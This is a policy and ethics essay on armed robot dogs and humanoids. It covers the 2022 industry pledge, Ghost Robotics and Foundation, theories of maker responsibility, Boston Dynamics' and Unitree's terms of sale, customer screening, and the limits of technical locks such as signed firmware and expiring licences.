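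Unarmed work for governments is allowed on either reading of the pledge. A 2022 article from The Verge, reproduced on cur.at, pointed out that signatories' robots could still do surveillance and reconnaissance alongside soldiers or police. In August 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) announced plans to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spot robots for inspection, "situational awareness" and hazard assessment. According to ABC News' *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (2026), the procurement notice also mentioned border and infrastructure security. Terpstra (2026) reported in *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* that by late September the agency had a contract to use Spot to search dangerous places such as border tunnels. Boston Dynamics did not respond to Cox's request for comment.

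ICE's stated purpose does not break the pledge. The letter opens by warning that people could use robots to "invade civil rights or to threaten, harm, or intimidate others", but it attributes this danger to "untrustworthy people", and its promises concern only weapons. A family that finds a robot dog at its door during an immigration raid might well feel intimidated without seeing a gun. Boston Dynamics' own rules go a little further than the letter by also forbidding uses that violate privacy and civil rights laws, but this helps only where a law already protects the person.

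Robots from two signatories also work for the US Air Force. Asylon Robotics, an integrator in Pennsylvania, builds its DroneDog from a Spot, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the Air Force had chosen Asylon to test a network of ground and flying robots for inspecting planes. On 1 December the Air Force awarded Asylon almost $2 million to add Agility's humanoid Digit to the team, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026). The base involved maintains F-15 fighters, among other aircraft. A robot that helps inspect an F-15 helps keep a weapon in service, but it would be a stretch to call the robot itself weaponized. The signatories' pledge covers weaponizing the robot itself, so it leaves many military uses open.

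Police forces are a harder case because the letter defers to agencies that "uphold their laws", which is reassuring only if those laws limit armed robots. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) says in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans have no laws protecting them from police enforcement by armed drones and robots.

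### Ghost Robotics' opposite policy

Notably, Tesla and Ghost Robotics did not sign the 2022 pledge. Tesla had unveiled a prototype of its humanoid robot, Optimus, the week before. Ghost Robotics had an entirely different policy.

Jiren Parikh, who ran Ghost until his death in March 2022, explained the policy to TechCrunch in remarks that The Verge repeated. He said Ghost would not dictate how government customers used its robots and, because it was selling to the military, did not know what they did with them. It did "draw the line on where they're sold", selling only to the United States and allied governments. Ben Franklin Technology Partners' *Meet The Startup Behind The Robot ‘Dogs’* names Singapore, Australia and Britain among the foreign customers. Parikh's successor, Gavin Kenneally, repeated the allies-only rule to The Washington Times (2022). By then, the company had shipped more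 than 200 robots to over 25 national security customers.

Ghost has since defended this policy. It applauds the spirit of the open letter but says that in a democracy the elected government should decide such an important question, not individual companies. It cites Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, and the State Department's control over which foreign customers may buy advanced technology.

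This argument has some merit. A robot company has no mandate to decide how a country defends itself, and it would be strange for an army to rely on its suppliers' conscience. But the argument doesn't fully support Ghost's position. Directive 3000.09 applies to the US Department of Defense, not to Singapore's forces or a county sheriff. In 2022, Kenneally told The Washington Times that there were no approval issues or restrictions on shipping the robots anywhere. If he was right, export control is a weaker check than Ghost implies, though he may have meant only the unarmed robot. And a government's permission to buy something doesn't oblige any company to sell it, which Ghost already accepts by choosing its customers. If Ghost can judge which governments deserve its robots, it can also judge some of the uses.

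Ghost has not been as neutral about use as Parikh's remarks suggest. *Kenneally Testimony*, the written statement Kenneally gave Congress in June 2023, described perimeter security at eight Air Force bases, drug detection and the rescue of migrants, and did not mention weapons. According to Poulson's *Philly weaponized robotics firm is in hiding*, the company later published its own video in which a Vision 60 uses an assault rifle to kill two armed men. A company that only declined to dictate how customers used its robots would not need to make such a video. The video came out about four months after a South Korean weapons manufacturer announced that it was acquiring Ghost.

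### Where the humanoid makers stand

The pledge covers "advanced-mobility" robots of any shape, so it applies to Agility's Digit, Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Unitree's humanoids. Figure, an American humanoid maker that did not sign the pledge, set a stricter policy. In its 2022 master plan, it ruled out military and defence applications, as well as any role that required a robot to harm people. Ruling out defence work would exclude even the aircraft inspections that Digit is to help with.

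Foundation, a newer company in San Francisco, wants the weapons work that the companies in the 2022 pledge refuse. OODA Loop's *AI-powered soldiers* described Foundation in October 2025 as breaking with those companies. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told Assembly Magazine (2025) that pretending robots needn't carry weapons "sounds virtuous on face value, but it really isn't". *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Foundation had a $24 million Pentagon contract by September 2026.

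Pathak argues that a humanoid can enter a building in place of a soldier and go directly to its target, when an army might otherwise bomb the building. He also argues that a large enough force of such robots would deter wars. Campbell, in a magazine article on the company, contrasts this with critics' worries about accountability and the escalation of conflict. If a government loses no soldiers by sending robots, it may send them more readily, so saving soldiers' lives would not necessarily reduce total deaths.

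In December 2025, Foundation planned to build 10,000 humanoids in 2026, but by September it had deployed about ten. Its first model, the Phantom MK-1, has no battery and cannot work in harsh weather, according to The Business Standard's *Could humanoid robots become the next soldiers on the battlefield?*. The American trial involves handling weapons but not firing them, though Pathak says the testing in Ukraine includes weaponization, according to humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*. The company says Phantom would not make combat decisions with full autonomy, NextGen Defense reports.

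The same humanoid.guide report describes Phantom as a "general purpose military humanoid". That phrase makes sense only if a general-purpose robot can be military, whereas the 2022 letter seems to assume that such robots are civilian by definition. A robot that can open doors, carry boxes and pick up tools can also pick up a rifle, so nobody has to mount a weapon on it. The pledge's phrase "attachment of weaponry" therefore suits robot dogs better than robots with hands.

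A voluntary pledge also depends on whoever runs the company. Rohit Prasad, formerly Amazon's head scientist for artificial intelligence, became chief executive of Boston Dynamics in October 2026. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) describes a company preparing to manufacture humanoids on a large scale. There is no sign that Prasad intends to drop the pledge, but he could, and the letter sets out no procedure or consequence for leaving it.

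### Does the integrator's choice clear the maker?

A maker that has signed nothing, or has kept every promise it made, may still owe something to the people whom an armed version of its robot could hurt. Those who deny this usually begin with the integrator. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that when a person does harm freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, we normally trace the cause back to that person and no further. On this view, Unitree only sold a walking machine, and the inventor Alexander Atamanov chose to put a submachine gun on one, so if he had shot somebody, the shooting would have been his act.

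That is right about Atamanov, but it doesn't settle the question about Unitree. Hart and Honoré themselves recognised that people can be responsible for giving others the opportunity to do harm, as when a decorator leaves a client's house unlocked and a thief walks in. The thief is no less guilty because of the decorator's carelessness, but the decorator is also responsible if they had a duty to lock the door. Similarly, the integrator, who acted freely, is most to blame, but the maker may still have had a duty to take precautions.

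Another defence is that a rival would sell the robot anyway. According to Hiru News, Pathak makes a national version of this argument, saying that China is pursuing armed humanoids and the West needs to keep up. For quadrupeds, the claim that a rival would sell has some factual support. Chinese companies quickly copied Ben Katz's actuators, and a buyer whom Unitree turned away could probably find another cheap robot dog. But if all the cheap makers refused, an integrator would have to look at something like the Vision 60, which costs about a hundred times as much as a Go2, a price that would stop most hobbyists but not an army.

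Even where the claim is true, it is a poor general excuse, because it would also excuse dealing in stolen goods wherever another dealer would take them. In a related case that Bernard Williams discussed in 1973, an unemployed chemist named George can take a job in chemical and biological weapons research, and if he refuses, a keener man will get it. Williams thought it wrong to conclude that George must accept, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. This supports a company that refuses to sell, but showing that a company that does sell is acting wrongly requires a separate argument about the sale.

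The rival argument is strongest against a company acting alone, because it pays for screening while its competitors win the customers who don't want to wait. An industry pledge is supposed to solve this problem by getting competitors to act together. The 2022 letter did so only partly, because although Unitree, which sells the cheapest robots of the well-known makers, signed it, the wording required almost nothing of the company's online sales.

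Makers also say that they cannot police owners, as Unitree's marketing manager did in 2024. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but makers are partly responsible for their own lack of control. A company that sells through open marketplaces, keeps no record of serial numbers and asks no questions will know very little about its customers. Philosophers call such ignorance culpable when it results from an earlier failure to learn something one should have learned, as Holly Smith argued in "Culpable Ignorance" (1983). Parikh's remark that Ghost did not know what armies did with its robots is a clearer example than anything Unitree has said, because Ghost had few customers and could have asked them.

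However, no plausible amount of screening would have let Unitree predict what a stranger would do with a second-hand Go1. Makers can therefore only be required to make a reasonable effort, and a maker that does so but fails to prevent misuse is not to blame.

### Foreseeability, profit and control

The opposite case starts from what makers can foresee. A maker only has to know that some customers will arm its robots, not which customers or which robots. The six signatories put this knowledge in writing in October 2022, when they warned that people were arming commercially available robots, so none of them could later claim to be unaware of the possibility.

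Being able to foresee misuse is not enough to show that a maker should stop selling a product. Truck makers know that militias mount machine guns on pickups, and kitchen suppliers know that some knives will be used in stabbings, but hardly anyone thinks they should stop selling trucks and knives. What makers owe also depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and how easily they could reduce it. The likelihood counts in robot makers' favor, because known cases are so rare. The severity counts against them, as the letter's signatories acknowledged when they wrote that arming remote-controlled machines which can go where people live and work "raises new risks of harm". Someone using an armed robot dog can be somewhere else during the attack, while someone firing a gun mounted on a truck has to be there.

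The remaining consideration is how much of a burden a precaution imposes. A maker who foresees the harm has little excuse for omitting a useful precaution that imposes little burden, but has a good excuse if the precaution would ruin the robot for honest buyers. Most of the disagreement is about this burden, and settling it requires facts about how well each safeguard works as well as philosophical argument.

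Profit is a weaker reason to hold makers responsible than it first appears. Unitree earned less than one engineer's annual salary on the robots that people are known to have armed, and it would have earned the same if the buyers had used them peacefully. But it does profit from openness. An adaptable robot with a public software kit sells well because buyers can do what they like with it, and that freedom also makes it easy to arm. It seems fair to expect a company to spend part of what it earns from openness on limiting the resulting damage. The argument from profit is stronger against Ghost, whose revenue has come mainly from military orders, and strongest against Foundation, which is selling the prospect of armed robots.

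Robot makers, unlike most sellers, keep some control over their products. They may be able to push an update, cut off support or disable an account years after the sale. People who can prevent a serious harm without much sacrifice are generally thought to have some duty to do so. One objection is that this control is itself dangerous, because a company that can switch off an integrator's robot can also switch off a fire brigade's, and so can anyone who breaks into its servers. That is a good reason to limit the control and to say in advance when the maker will use it, but it does not excuse a maker that already has it, knows about a specific armed robot and does nothing.

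### Complicity and many hands

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone complicit in another person's wrong, and the disagreement matters for Unitree. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are responsible for what a group does when they intentionally take part in its project, even if their own contribution made no difference. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin looked instead, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), at whether a person contributed to the wrong and knew, or should have known, that they were doing so.

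Ghost took part in SWORD's project and contributed the robot knowingly, so on both accounts it would share in the wrong if someone used that system for an unlawful killing. If a soldier used it lawfully in a just war, there might be no wrong to share in. There is no evidence that Unitree intended to join any military project, so it is probably not complicit on Kutz's account. It might be on Lepora and Goodin's, depending on what it should have known about the buyer. I would not be surprised if most people's judgment of Unitree depended on this difference without their noticing it.

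When many people contribute to an outcome in many ways, it is difficult to say who is responsible for it. Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). The Russian exhibit is a small example. Unitree blamed resellers, and a reseller could say that it had sold a toy.

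Neither author concluded that nobody is responsible. A practical answer is to assign duties in advance, according to what each party can do. The maker keeps records of serial numbers, the reseller records who bought which robot, and the integrator is responsible for the weapon. When an armed robot turns up, an investigator can then ask who failed in their duty, which is easier than working out each party's share of the blame.

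### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The principles are not a treaty, but they set out what the UN expects of every company, including those that never signed the 2022 letter. They distinguish between companies that cause harm, companies that contribute to it through their own activities, and companies that are directly linked to it through their products and business relationships without having contributed.

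What the company should do depends on how it is connected to the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop and help provide a remedy. If it contributes to the harm, it should stop contributing, use its influence to reduce any remaining harm, and help provide a remedy. If it is only linked to the harm, it should use whatever influence it has over the party doing the harm and try to gain more if it has too little. In that case, the principles do not require it to provide a remedy itself.

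An operator who shoots an unarmed civilian with an armed robot causes the harm. Ghost would probably have contributed to it if the operator used the SWORD system, because Ghost worked on combining the rifle with the robot. Unitree's position is less certain. If the Chinese army obtained its robots from universities that had bought them from Unitree, the company would be linked to any abuse the army committed with them. If a robot had changed hands several times between strangers, Unitree might have no meaningful business relationship with the operator.

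John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, later described a link to harm and a contribution to it as lying on a continuum, so a company can move from one to the other. Its place depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, how far it knew or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to prevent it were. Unitree has not encouraged anyone to arm its robots. But each new case makes it harder for the company to say that it could not have known, and public statements of disapproval are a weak effort at prevention. If Unitree keeps selling its robots the same way and one of them injures somebody, the claim that it was only linked to the harm will be weaker than it was in 2022.

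No documented case yet involves an injury, but under the principles, companies should also look for potential harms and act on them early. For a maker of cheap robots, that means starting with its resellers, the business partners it can influence most because it decides whether to keep supplying them.

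## Terms of sale, customer screening and resale

The 2022 pledge binds only the companies that signed it. To bind a customer, a maker has to write a rule into the contract of sale. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), the buyer of the quadruped robot Spot promises not to use it to harm or intimidate a person or animal, "as a weapon, or to enable any weapon". The last phrase would arguably cover an unarmed Spot that carried ammunition or scouted for a gunner somewhere else.

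### What Spot's customers agree to

The contract binds the person or organisation named on the order, who accepts the terms by ordering or paying. Before the first delivery, American police forces and other public safety agencies must also publish a policy on how they will use Spot, and the policy should address weaponization. Boston Dynamics leaves the content of that policy to the agency, but the weapon clause applies to police too.

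A buyer who breaks the clause loses the warranty, so Boston Dynamics no longer has to repair the robot. This penalty works only briefly, because the standard warranty lasts twelve months unless the buyer pays for a service plan. Losing the software is more serious. The buyer owns the robot's body but only licenses its software, for a period set in the order. Using Spot as a weapon ends the licence automatically, and the company may then disable some or all of the robot's functions. It could also decline to renew an expired licence.

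If an armed Spot injures a bystander who sues Boston Dynamics, the contract also requires the buyer to defend the company and cover what it has to pay, except to the extent that the company's own negligence or misconduct caused the injury. The buyer also loses the contract's usual protection against claims for indirect losses.

Boston Dynamics' contract lets either side cancel an order on listed grounds, such as insolvency or an illegal intended use, but a lawful plan to arm the robot is not one of them. If the company accepts an order and learns before delivery that the customer plans to mount a gun on the robot where that is legal, it might find another legal argument for cancelling, but it would be simpler to add the missing ground to the contract.

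A lease gives the company much more control because it still owns the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) contain the same ban on weapons and require the customer to ensure that nobody else breaks it. The customer may not sublet the robot without written consent and must let the company inspect it on ten days' notice. "Credible information" that a customer intends to violate a material term counts as a default, so Boston Dynamics can act before anyone fits a weapon. It may then cancel the lease, demand the remaining rent and repossess the robot "wherever found, with or without legal process".

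Repossession might be less simple in practice. The remedies clause begins by requiring ten days' written notice, but the line on repossession waives notice, so a customer could dispute a repossession made without it. American commercial law also generally allows an owner to repossess leased goods without going to court only if this causes no breach of the peace, which is hard to guarantee if the robot is armed.

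### Unitree's narrower promise

In the disclaimer for its robot dogs, Unitree makes the user promise not to support terrorism, nuclear facilities, biological and chemical weapons, or "any other military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". Unitree doesn't specify which nation's security it means. If it means China's, a Chinese army drill with a rifle on a Go2 would hardly jeopardize it. A private person who uses an armed robot dog to shoot at targets on a lawful range has no military purpose. Neither user would clearly break the promise, although both have armed a robot, which the company publicly says it opposes.

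Other Unitree rules might incidentally apply to customers who arm their robots. Unitree prohibits unauthorised modification, and its *Terms & Policies* void the warranty if a customer modifies a robot without permission. The free warranty also excludes damage from overloading. But these rules would treat a gun like any other unapproved or overweight attachment, and Unitree states no specific penalty for breaking the promise about military use.

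On paper, Unitree's terms have an advantage over Boston Dynamics' because they are meant to cover a second owner as well as the first. Anyone who uses the robot is "deemed" to have accepted them. But a court might well refuse to hold someone to terms that came with another person's purchase and that they had never seen.

A broader ban would not be hard to write. *Varnostna Navodila Unitree Humanoids*, safety instructions on a Slovenian reseller's website, prohibits "military or security-sensitive applications" of Unitree's humanoids and the development, production or use of weapons. It is unclear whether Unitree or the reseller chose that wording.

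### The paintball gun

The weapon rules for Spot have been tested publicly once, in February 2021, when the New York art group MSCHF mounted a .68-calibre paintball gun on a Spot it had bought and put the robot in a performance space in Brooklyn. Digital Trends reported that members of the public could drive the robot and fire the gun over the internet, with control passing to a new person every two minutes.

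Boston Dynamics had known about the project for months, but not about the gun. A representative told the Daily Dot that MSCHF had first described some sort of art project, and that Boston Dynamics later suggested alternatives, such as giving Spot an arm and a paintbrush. According to The Next Web, the company had considered taking part but backed out when it learned about the gun. MSCHF said that Boston Dynamics had offered it two more Spots for free if it removed the gun. If so, the company was offering an incentive to follow a rule it could supposedly enforce.

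Boston Dynamics publicly condemned the event a few days beforehand. Vice's *Boston Dynamics* recounts that the company said its terms prohibited using the robot to harm or intimidate people or animals, and that violating them would void the warranty on the $74,500 machine. MSCHF held the event anyway. The next day, Inquirer Technology's *Art installation showcases robo-dog paintball rampage; Boston Dynamics condemns use of tech* (2021) reported that the group had given the public free control of the armed robot.

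The event ended when Spot stopped working properly, according to The Conversation. There is no evidence that Boston Dynamics switched the robot off, although MSCHF had warned beforehand that every Spot had a "backdoor override". Inexperienced strangers had been driving the robot around a room full of objects, which is enough to explain a breakdown. There is no public record of a lawsuit, or of whether the company cancelled the warranty.

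It is also debatable whether MSCHF broke the rule as the company summarised it at the time. The paintballs hit artworks in a space without an audience, so it is hard to say who was harmed or intimidated. That defence would be weaker under the current terms, which include the words "as a weapon, or to enable any weapon".

Vice concluded that Boston Dynamics had no control over a Spot once it had sold it, and thought this was good because companies have used licences to take away the ordinary rights of ownership. Today's contract does give the company some control, because it allows the company to disable the robot. The concern about ownership is still valid, since Spot's terms let the company disable a robot for "unstructured use" in a home as well as for carrying a gun. Buyers would have more reason to accept this power if it applied only to weapons and other serious dangers.

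### Where a contract stops working

MSCHF's breach was easy to detect because MSCHF advertised it. An integrator who works in private gives the maker no evidence to act on. Boston Dynamics may use data from the robot when it handles a repair request, but someone who has mounted a gun on a Spot can avoid requesting repairs. The company can also inspect leased robots, but it must give ten days' notice, which leaves enough time to unbolt the weapon.

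A maker that discovers a breach then has to show what it lost, because courts normally award damages for breach of contract to compensate for a loss. If a customer arms a robot without hurting anyone, the maker has already received the full price and has lost only some of its reputation, which is difficult to value. Spot's terms set no fixed sum that a customer owes for breaking the weapon clause. A maker could ask a court to order the customer to stop, but it would have to learn of the plan in time. Boston Dynamics had at least a few days' notice of MSCHF's event, and there is no sign that it sought such an order.

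Terms of sale ordinarily don't apply to someone who buys a robot secondhand, because a contract binds only the people who made it. Spot's buyers own the hardware and can resell it. Boston Dynamics requires universities that bought at a discount to either wait two years before selling to a non-academic buyer or repay the discount. This rule protects the company's prices, and after two years a university can sell to anyone without asking how the buyer will use the robot.

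US patent law gives robot makers little help in enforcing conditions of sale. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), Lexmark had sold printer cartridges on condition that buyers use them once and not resell them. The US Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights ended with the first sale, so it could not use them to enforce the condition against a company that later acquired the cartridges. Lexmark might still have a contract claim against the original buyer. A maker that sold a robot on condition that nobody arm it would be in much the same position.

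Software is different because the maker licenses it rather than selling it. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled against a man who resold used copies of a design program, because the firm he got them from had held only a licence. Spot's buyers may not transfer its software either. A second owner could therefore lawfully own the robot but have no right to run the program that makes it walk. This gives Boston Dynamics more control over second owners than the weapon clause does, but it restricts honest ones too. It would be fairer to let the licence pass to a new owner who registers and accepts the same ban on weapons.

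### Screening a buyer, step by step

Because contracts are hard to enforce after a sale, makers have good reason to check customers before selling. End-use screening means checking who a buyer is and what they want the product for, before and after the sale.

A seller first identifies the organisation behind a buyer's name, payment card and delivery address, then checks it against government lists of restricted buyers. Before the MSCHF event, Boston Dynamics said publicly that it checks purchase requests against the US government's denied persons list, which names people and firms that have lost their export privileges. This check is inexpensive and can be mostly automated, but it only finds buyers whom a government has already caught doing something else, and MSCHF was presumably not on the list.

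Lists also fail when someone in the supply chain ignores them. In October 2026, a Chinese university with deep ties to the PLA bought advanced Nvidia chips despite being on a US export blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

A more careful seller also checks the buyer's defence contracts, licences for secret work and published research, which are often public. It asks for a written statement of purpose and compares it with the order, since a school that wants one robot for teaching shouldn't need a heavy industrial model and a dozen spare batteries. If doubts remain, the seller can refuse the sale, or require that the robot stay at a named site and that the buyer report any transfer. After the sale, it can compare the serial numbers of the robots it sold with those in repair requests and news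 photographs.

Boston Dynamics can afford to check customers by hand. Suppose a check takes an hour of staff time and costs $100. That is slightly more than 0.1 percent of the price of a Spot, but about 6 percent of the price of a Unitree Go2, which costs $1,600 according to Martina. Unitree's sales volume would also make manual checks difficult. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that the company sold 33,294 quadrupeds from 2023 to 2025, about 30 a day, and earned nearly 44 percent of its main business revenue abroad in 2025.

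Even so, spending an hour on screening for each of 18,000 robots a year would take about ten full-time staff and, on the same assumption, cost $1.8 million, less than 1 percent of Unitree's 2025 revenue of 1.70 billion yuan. The true figure could be lower, because some customers buy many robots at once and a computer could clear most of the others. Unitree can therefore afford to screen its direct customers. Its bigger difficulty is that many people buy its robots from other sellers.

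### The university sales

Universities are a good test of customer screening because they buy openly and in their own names. Nearly 30 Chinese institutions bought Unitree products over about five years, according to the Chinese news outlet WallStreetCN. Kharon examined procurement records from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held government or military licences for classified defence research and manufacturing. At least five were on American or Canadian export control lists.

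The clearest warning sign was a Unitree purchase by North University of China, which has a long record in weapons research and is nicknamed "First School for People's Ordnance". In documents from December 2022, the university gave the purpose as "weapon science and technology". Only two months earlier, Unitree had promised to review customers' intended applications when possible.

Asking the buyer's purpose would have flagged this sale, because the university had written it down, and so would looking up the buyer's work. A check against government lists might not have, since Kharon doesn't say whether North University was one of the listed customers. Moreover, the American list that includes several Chinese universities restricts the supply of American goods and technology, so it doesn't automatically stop a Chinese company from selling to one of them.

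"Weapon science and technology" is also a standard translation of the name of an academic discipline in China, so the document may record which field the robot was for and not a plan to arm it. Kharon doesn't report what the university did with the robot, or whether Unitree saw the document. But a company that has promised to prevent weaponization should at least call a customer that gives weapons science as its purpose. If Unitree made the sale itself and asked no questions, it went against the intent of its promise and probably violated the exact terms.

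Most of the other sales would be harder to judge. Unitree's customers included Harbin Institute of Technology, which the United States blacklisted in 2020 for trying to use American technology in Chinese missile programmes. But it is also a large university, where someone might want a quadruped to study walking. Tongji University, which has bid for PLA contracts, spent $1.15 million on Unitree products in March 2025 and said they were for research and student training, which may be entirely true. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, warned Kharon that a robot sold for "biomechanics research" could end up in a targeting system. Screening at the time of sale cannot rule that out, because a university can later change how it uses the robot or lend it to another department.

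Refusing to sell to any university with a defence licence would be safer but much more expensive. If the two counts cover roughly the same customers, it would exclude more than a quarter of the Chinese institutions that buy from Unitree, and there is no evidence that any of the eight armed a robot. Unitree also has a commercial reason not to screen these customers closely. According to Kharon's 2026 investigation, Unitree credited research and education customers with driving its shift towards humanoids in its filings for a stock market listing, and didn't mention military applications.

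Unitree's English terms require users of its robot dogs to promise that they are not subject to trade restrictions "by any country", and at least five of the universities could not truthfully have promised this. Unitree may use different contracts for sales inside China, but if the English terms applied, it had a ground for refusing these customers and seems not to have used it. *Pentagon accuses Alibaba and Baidu of aiding Chinese Military* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department put Unitree on a list of alleged Chinese military companies in June 2026. Unitree itself could therefore no longer make the promise as easily.

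The Chinese government will begin some screening of its own on 29 December 2026, when it will start requiring export licences for certain items related to legged robots, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). Export licences do not apply to sales to universities within China.

### The armed robots that screening would have missed

The documented cases are less encouraging than the university records. In several of them, the buyer had a harmless explanation or never dealt with the maker.

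| Armed robot | What a careful seller could have learned | Would screening have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| MSCHF's Spot, 2021 | An art group with an art project | No |
| Alexander Atamanov's robot, 2022 | An inventor with an aircraft business | Probably not |
| The M-81 in Russia, 2022 | A months-old company registered at an apartment building | Perhaps, if it bought directly |
| The US Marines' Go1, 2023 | A military customer, if the Marines gave their name | Only if they bought openly |
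| Robots in Chinese army exercises, 2024 and 2025 | Depends on an unknown supply route | Easily for an army order; less likely for a university's |
| The Chongqing college's robots, 2025 | A college that could plausibly want them for teaching | Probably not |

Of these cases, the college most clearly shows the limits of screening customers before a sale. It had an obvious educational use for robots, and nothing in Kharon's account suggests that it held a defence licence. Its students and teachers then helped to arm two robots. Only a check after the sale would have caught this, and it would have been easy because the college posted the pictures itself. Unitree could then have refused it spare parts and further orders.

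Resellers account for much of the remaining problem. Unitree blamed them for the Russian robot in 2022, but it could change its arrangement with them. Official resellers could keep records of their buyers, pass on the ban on weapons and report suspicious orders. These measures would not cover private owners who sell used robots online.

### DJI's suspension of sales

The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for small camera drones. In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, both armies were using its drones to find targets. DJI said its distributors had agreed not to sell to customers who clearly planned a military use, and that it would stop working with any distributor that broke this commitment. A few days later, it went beyond screening customers and suspended all business in both countries.

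DJI's products kept reaching the front after the suspension. In March 2023 The New York Times reported, citing Russian customs data, that China had shipped more than $12 million worth of drones and drone parts to Russia since the invasion. The shipments included DJI products and often came through small middlemen. Ukraine bought on an even larger scale, and its prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, said in 2023 that the country was buying about 60 percent of the world's output of DJI's Mavic drones. Neither figure shows how many drones the armies would have had without the suspension, which may have raised prices or caused delays.

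Unitree would probably see similar leakage if it stopped selling to a country, since its robots are also cheap, portable and easy to buy elsewhere. But screening is probably more effective than the comparison with camera drones suggests, because two armies at war needed those drones badly enough to pay middlemen and route deliveries through other countries. So far, hardly anyone needs an armed robot dog that badly. A refused order and a few awkward questions might deter a hobbyist or a small company, though an army that wants the robots will find another seller.

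## Technical locks in the robot

A contract of sale relies on the buyer's honesty, or on the maker finding out when the buyer breaks it. A lock built into the robot's hardware or software might work without either. The signatories of the 2022 pledge promised to explore such features. Some of the technology is already on sale, though robot makers designed it for another purpose.

Spot's security features are meant to protect the customer. *Spot and Site Hub Security* (Boston Dynamics, 2024) explains how the four-legged robot keeps out strangers who want to steal data or take control. A lock against weapons has to work against the customer, who owns the robot, has the administrator's password and can spend months alone with it. Boston Dynamics does not claim to offer this. It designed Spot mainly to resist network attackers and people with brief access to the machine, and it warns that someone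 with unlimited time and a stolen Spot might find new ways to reach its data.

The table shows what each lock could do against the three ways of combining a weapon with a robot, assuming the lock itself works.

| Lock | What it checks | Availability | Weapon only carried | Weapon connected to the robot's software | Learned model helps to aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Whether the maker issued the software | On sale | Nothing by itself | Nothing by itself, but protects other locks | The same |
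| Expiring licence | Date and serial number | On sale | Stops the robot at expiry, if the maker knows which one it is | The same | The same |
| Payload approval | Whether someone has accepted a connected device | On sale, but the owner decides | Nothing | Could block the weapon if the maker decided | Only if the weapon module connects to the robot |
| Geographic limit | The robot's position | Sold on drones; an idea for quadrupeds | Stops any robot in a forbidden place | The same | The same |
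| Remote shutdown | Nothing; a person decides | Partly available | Stops an online robot once someone reports it | The same | The same |
| Weapon detection | Images, weight or jolts | Proposed | Could notice the weapon | Could also use the connection as evidence | Could notice the module, depending on its shape and weight |

Stopping the robot does not necessarily stop a weapon mounted on it, because a gun with its own trigger and radio link can still fire when the robot can no longer walk.

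### Software that only the maker can change

Before Spot runs any program, it checks a digital signature, which Boston Dynamics creates from the program with a secret key. The robot holds a matching public key that can verify a signature but cannot create one. If someone alters the program, the signature no longer matches and Spot will not operate. These checks begin when the owner switches the robot on and continue through each layer of software. Updates also need a valid signature.

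Signed firmware does not prevent anyone from arming a Spot, because an integrator's program can run on a separate computer and send ordinary commands through the software kit. The command to walk to a doorway and turn left is the same whether the robot carries a camera or a gun. Signing still helps protect the other locks, most of which are also software. If owners could freely replace the firmware, they could remove a licence check or a weapon detector.

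The disadvantage is that owners cannot repair or improve that software themselves, even for good reasons. Boston Dynamics also restricts physical repairs. Under the lease, the company or an affiliate it has approved must carry out all repairs. Buyers may lose their warranty if they repair or modify a Spot without permission, unless the law allows the repair. If Boston Dynamics stopped issuing updates, customers could not fix security flaws in robots that still worked.

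Boston Dynamics already has a partial solution for researchers, who can buy a special licence to program Spot's individual joints if they acknowledge that the robot may then behave in unexpected ways. A maker can therefore give deeper access to customers it has checked without unlocking every robot it sells.

### Licences that run out

Spot also checks for a software licence. A programming file from Boston Dynamics (2022) lists the possible results: valid, expired, not yet valid, malformed, missing, or belonging to a robot with a different serial number. None of these results depends on what the robot is carrying, so someone at the company has to learn about the weapon and decide not to renew the licence.

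Michael Perry, then a vice president at Boston Dynamics, said in 2020 that refusing to renew a licence would eventually deactivate the robot, according to Gadgets 360. If licences last a year and the company learns of a weapon at a random point in that year, the robot will keep working for another six months on average. Monthly licences would cut the average delay to about two weeks, but every honest customer would have to renew twelve times a year.

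Frequent licence renewals need not burden most customers. Sphere Drones' *Boston Dynamics Spot software release version 3.1* describes an option for Spot to fetch new licences automatically from the maker's server. Customers can still install licences by hand on robots without an internet connection. For a robot inspecting a mine or a secure plant, someone would have to do this every month, and forgetting could halt an inspection.

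Licence expiry has an advantage over remote shutdown, because a robot that never goes online still needs a new licence to keep working. But the maker must know which robot's licence to refuse, and footage like that in the documented cases rarely identifies an individual robot.

### Who approves a payload

Spot has two ports that supply power and data to equipment on its back. A device that connects to the robot's software can register through one of these ports, and a person must then approve it. Emesent's *Configuration & Setup*, a manual for a mapping device called Hovermap, describes this approval. The controller shows an amber "Unauthorized Payload" alert. The customer then enters the administrator's credentials, finds the device in a list and taps "Authorize".

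This protects the customer from an unknown device, but it would not stop an integrator from buying a Spot and connecting a gun to it, because the integrator would be the one approving the gun.

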